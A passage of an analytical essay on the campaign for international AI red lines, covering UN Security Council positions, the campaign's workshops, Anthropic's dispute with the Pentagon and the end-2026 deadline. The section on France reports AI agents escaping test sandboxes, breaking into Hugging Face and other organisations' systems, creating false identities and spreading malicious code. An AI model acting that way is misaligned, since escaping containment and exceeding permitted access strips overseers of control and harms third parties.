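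In comments after the debate, Segerie wrote that almost all members of the Council were in favour of "AI regulation or setting red lines". That description could include members who wanted regulation without red lines, and the statements he quoted from Guterres, China and France were all about weapons or human control. He also argued that the United States had not rejected every international norm, because President Trump had told the General Assembly that his administration would pioneer an AI verification system to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention. But that system would use AI to police biological weapons and would not restrict AI itself.

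Two smaller countries mentioned privacy, but neither asked for a prohibition. Somalia's president wanted global standards to cover privacy and algorithmic bias, and Guyana's foreign minister listed "privacy infringements" among the ways people could misuse AI. Other speakers described monitoring as something AI does well. Lee said AI was making intelligence and surveillance more precise, and Denmark's representative wanted peacekeepers to track troops with AI that analyses satellite and drone data. Slovenia's president, Nataša Pirc Musar, said she was a former human rights lawyer who had worked on data protection, but she spoke mostly about war.

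The setting probably explains much of this. The Council deals with international peace and security, and a government that spies on its own citizens is usually outside that remit. Klare's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports that the General Assembly met on AI the next day and discussed social and economic issues. Russia's representative doubted that AI as a general topic belonged in the Council. The representative also objected to rules that divide AI applications "into good and bad" and asked who would decide, a question that anyone proposing a list of prohibited uses would have to answer.

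At the end of the year, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement on AI and security. They wrote that the use of AI must comply with international law, including human rights law, but, as the Stimson Center noted, they took no position on how to govern it.

### Six workshops and six areas

According to the Global Call for AI Red Lines website, the campaign's organisers ran six workshops in six months, two in Paris and one each in New York, London, Singapore and Delhi. Participants included representatives of the EU, the UK, Brazil, India, Singapore, Japan, Canada, Denmark and UNESCO, as well as researchers from leading AI companies and civil society leaders. The organisers list no officials from the United States, China or Russia.

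The organisers say six areas came up every time: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. Seven of the ten examples in the FAQ fit one of these areas. The other three are mass surveillance, human impersonation, and AI control of nuclear launches. The organisers don't say whether participants considered these three and set them aside or never brought them up. They describe the result, with appropriate caution, as "potential convergence".

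### Possible reasons for the omissions

Participants may have treated impersonation as a kind of manipulation. If a government ran a million fake accounts that posed as ordinary voters, most people would call it mass manipulation. Guterres similarly discussed deepfakes at the Council as a threat to reliable information. But an insurance company whose chatbot pretends to be human deceives its customers one at a time, without manipulating a population. The organisers also kept impersonation as a separate example when they added superhuman persuasion to the FAQ. This explanation doesn't work for surveillance either, because a government can watch people without persuading them of anything.

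The choice of participants could explain both omissions. The organisers held the Singapore workshop at AAAI, a large conference for AI researchers, and one of the Paris workshops at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Engineers are more likely than privacy lawyers to attend either conference. However, the participants chose children's safety and mass manipulation, so their concerns evidently extended beyond extinction to social harms. This makes the omission of surveillance more surprising.

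Participants may have left out the three missing subjects because they thought existing rules were enough. Governments had already agreed to something about AI on each of them. UNESCO's members had accepted the sentence against mass surveillance and another on telling users when they are dealing with AI, and the United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons. But manipulation made the list even though the EU's AI Act already bans some manipulative systems. Nobody is known to have given existing law as a reason, and the organisers themselves want a binding treaty that builds on UNESCO's voluntary text.

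The FAQ suggests another reason. It calls red lines "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree" and argues that even rival governments want to avoid disasters that cross borders. An engineered virus released in one country will reach its neighbours, so they have a reason to negotiate over it. A government that monitors its own population mostly doesn't harm its neighbours. A ban on surveillance could therefore make less progress even if nobody opposed it. This is probably the best explanation for the surveillance item, since it follows from the campaign's own argument for why an agreement is feasible, but the organisers have not said that it influenced the workshops.

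There is no public evidence that any government practising mass surveillance objected at a workshop, although such governments have an obvious motive to protect the practice. All of UNESCO's members accepted the voluntary sentence. The American position doesn't single out surveillance. At the General Assembly's disarmament committee in 2025, the United States called efforts to control AI through the UN "counterproductive", an objection that would apply equally to a red line on pandemics. The best evidence of a government resisting a specific limit on surveillance comes from a military contract.

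### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026, the US Department of War wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful purposes", including the department's most sensitive intelligence work. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Their contract was worth $200 million.

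According to a timeline published by Tech Policy Press, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to give in on 24 February. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon hours later (Fortune, 2026). More than a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter urging their employers to uphold the same two limits as Anthropic.

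Anthropic argued that current models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance would violate individual rights, according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*. Better models could remove the first objection but not the second. The Pentagon argued that private companies should not be able to impose restrictions on these uses.

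Anthropic sued in California on 9 March. It won an early ruling there, but in April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the blacklisting while it collected evidence in a separate case, according to China Daily's *Court rebuffs Anthropic in AI battle with Pentagon* (2026). On 27 August Judge Rita Lin decided the California case in Anthropic's favour. She called the Pentagon's action "illegal and baseless" and wrote that invoking national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics".

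Axios expected the government to appeal, and the Washington case, about a designation under a different law, was still pending when Lin ruled. Even after a ruling against the Pentagon, Emil Michael, a senior official there, said Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. He may have meant the designation in the Washington case.

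*The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explained that Lin's order permanently blocks the punishment but leaves the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier. So a company may refuse to help with mass surveillance, though the government may then look for one that will. No court decided whether the surveillance itself would be legal.

Anthropic's limit was also narrower than the example in the FAQ because it protected only Americans. Claude could have helped monitor the entire population of another country without breaking the limit, whereas an international red line would cover everyone.

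In the dispute, one government fought hard against a written limit on surveillance, but that doesn't show that governments kept surveillance off the list of six areas. The Pentagon rejected the limit on autonomous weapons at the same time, and autonomous weapons are on the list. If a powerful military's resistance were enough to remove a subject, both subjects would be missing from it. The Pentagon also asked only for lawful uses and objected to a company setting the terms, so concluding that it planned to monitor Americans on a large scale would be a guess.

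The Global Call's FAQ mentions the dispute in its answer to whether red lines are possible. The dispute supports the call in one respect, since a company risked a large contract and much of its government business over a limit on surveillance. It also makes a good case for the binding agreement the call proposes. A voluntary limit works only while the customer has no other supplier, and here the customer had one the same day.

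### France and loss of control

Governments have focused far more on loss of control than on surveillance, largely because of what AI systems did in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped the isolated environment of an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). Anthropic reported four cases in which its models had reached other organisations' systems during similar tests.

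At the G7 summit in Evian in June, French President Emmanuel Macron urged wealthy democracies to regulate advanced AI together, and Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for an "international forum" to draw up guardrails, according to an AP report in Newsday. France held the presidency of the Security Council in September and used it to convene the Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, on 23 September.

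The foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, explained why in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026). He wrote that the incidents showed AI models can act outside the limits their designers set, and that France considered the risk serious enough for the Council. In his account, versions of Claude broke into a company's infrastructure and created false identities while trying to spread malicious code. Creating false identities is a form of impersonation, but it had become part of an international security problem only as something an AI system did by itself after getting out of a test. The FAQ's example of impersonation is about companies that don't tell users they are talking to a machine.

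Bengio told the ambassadors that AI agents had done things "that would be crimes if committed by a human", and called on governments to license the most advanced AI. Amodei warned that poorly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", as quoted in Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Altman said labs in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone.

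Governments were further apart than the people who briefed them. Two Xinhua reporters, Shang and Tan (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, summarised what each of the five permanent members wanted:

| Country | Position on 23 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| France | AI capabilities should grow no faster than people's ability to understand and control the risks; states should write common rules within the UN |
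| China | More international cooperation, with equal weight on development and safety |
| United Kingdom | Governments must ensure that AI is safe and that AI companies are transparent |
| United States | Rapid progress is no reason to pause |
| Russia | Humans must keep control of AI, but each state should decide on the controls itself |

The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports that China called for shared governance, while the United States again rejected international controls. The US position had barely changed in a year, even though the heads of two leading American AI companies were now asking for international cooperation at the same meeting.

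The United States and Russia both want to leave AI controls to national governments. An AI system that escapes in one country can attack computers in another, so purely national rules would leave a gap, which gives France a strong argument for common rules. With surveillance, national control means that the government doing the watching also writes the rules about it. Rights advocates therefore have more reason than anyone to want an outside authority, but France's argument about escaped AI systems doesn't help them get one.

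### The end-2026 deadline

In the FAQ, the organisers proposed several steps towards an agreement. They did not expect every government to take part at once and suggested that a "coalition of the willing" could start. They cited the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, which countries negotiated without the largest military powers.

| Proposed step | Date | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| States endorse initial red lines at the India AI Impact Summit | February 2026 | The campaign held a workshop there but reports no endorsement |
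| The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva produces a document defining red lines | July 2026 | No agreed list is known |
| The General Assembly starts work on a resolution inviting negotiations, or willing states launch treaty talks | End of 2026 | Neither is known to have happened by early December |

The Indian summit went badly for global AI rules. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Kratsios told the delegates that AI governance "must be local" and said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He spoke before the leaders issued their joint statement, according to AFP's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026). The Red Lines organisers list their achievements since the launch in some detail, and would surely have included any red line the summit endorsed.

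There is less evidence about Geneva, but in September Barrot was still urging states to start writing common rules, which suggests they had not agreed on a list two months earlier. By the end of October he was calling the Council meeting the first step in an international effort that would be irreversible but take time.

The organisers are more optimistic. They say they have engaged diplomats from more than 20 countries, and that Trump and Xi Jinping discussed the need for AI guardrails at their 2026 summit. In their account of events since the launch, they also claim that leaders including China's premier Li Qiang, US Vice President JD Vance and Pope Francis have voiced support for "binding international guardrails on AI". However, Francis died five months before the launch, and Vance's government has repeatedly told the UN that it opposes global governance of AI.

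UNESCO's network of civil society groups and academics now has a subgroup on red lines, which could matter for the rights items. The subgroup is reviewing earlier proposals and holding events to refine new ones. UNESCO's members have already accepted the sentence against mass surveillance, so the subgroup is a natural place for campaigners to raise it again. But the subgroup can only make recommendations, and governments would still have to negotiate.

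The deadline will almost certainly pass without an agreement. By early December governments had not agreed on what the red lines should be, let alone how to enforce them, and the signatories had asked for both. A treaty of that kind normally takes years.

Even if the organisers' plan had fully succeeded, it would not have met the signatories' demand. Its last step was a resolution inviting negotiations or a ministerial statement launching them, so talks would have been just about to begin when the deadline expired. A resolution or joint statement in December would therefore satisfy the FAQ but not the text that people signed. The organisers probably never expected a working agreement by the deadline, though an ambitious date could still help get governments moving.

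Guterres also seems likely to miss his own deadline of the end of 2026 for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Diplomats had discussed the subject for over a decade, and China and France had both supported a treaty in principle. On 24 November 2026 he was still telling the Security Council that "killer robots must have no place in our future", according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).
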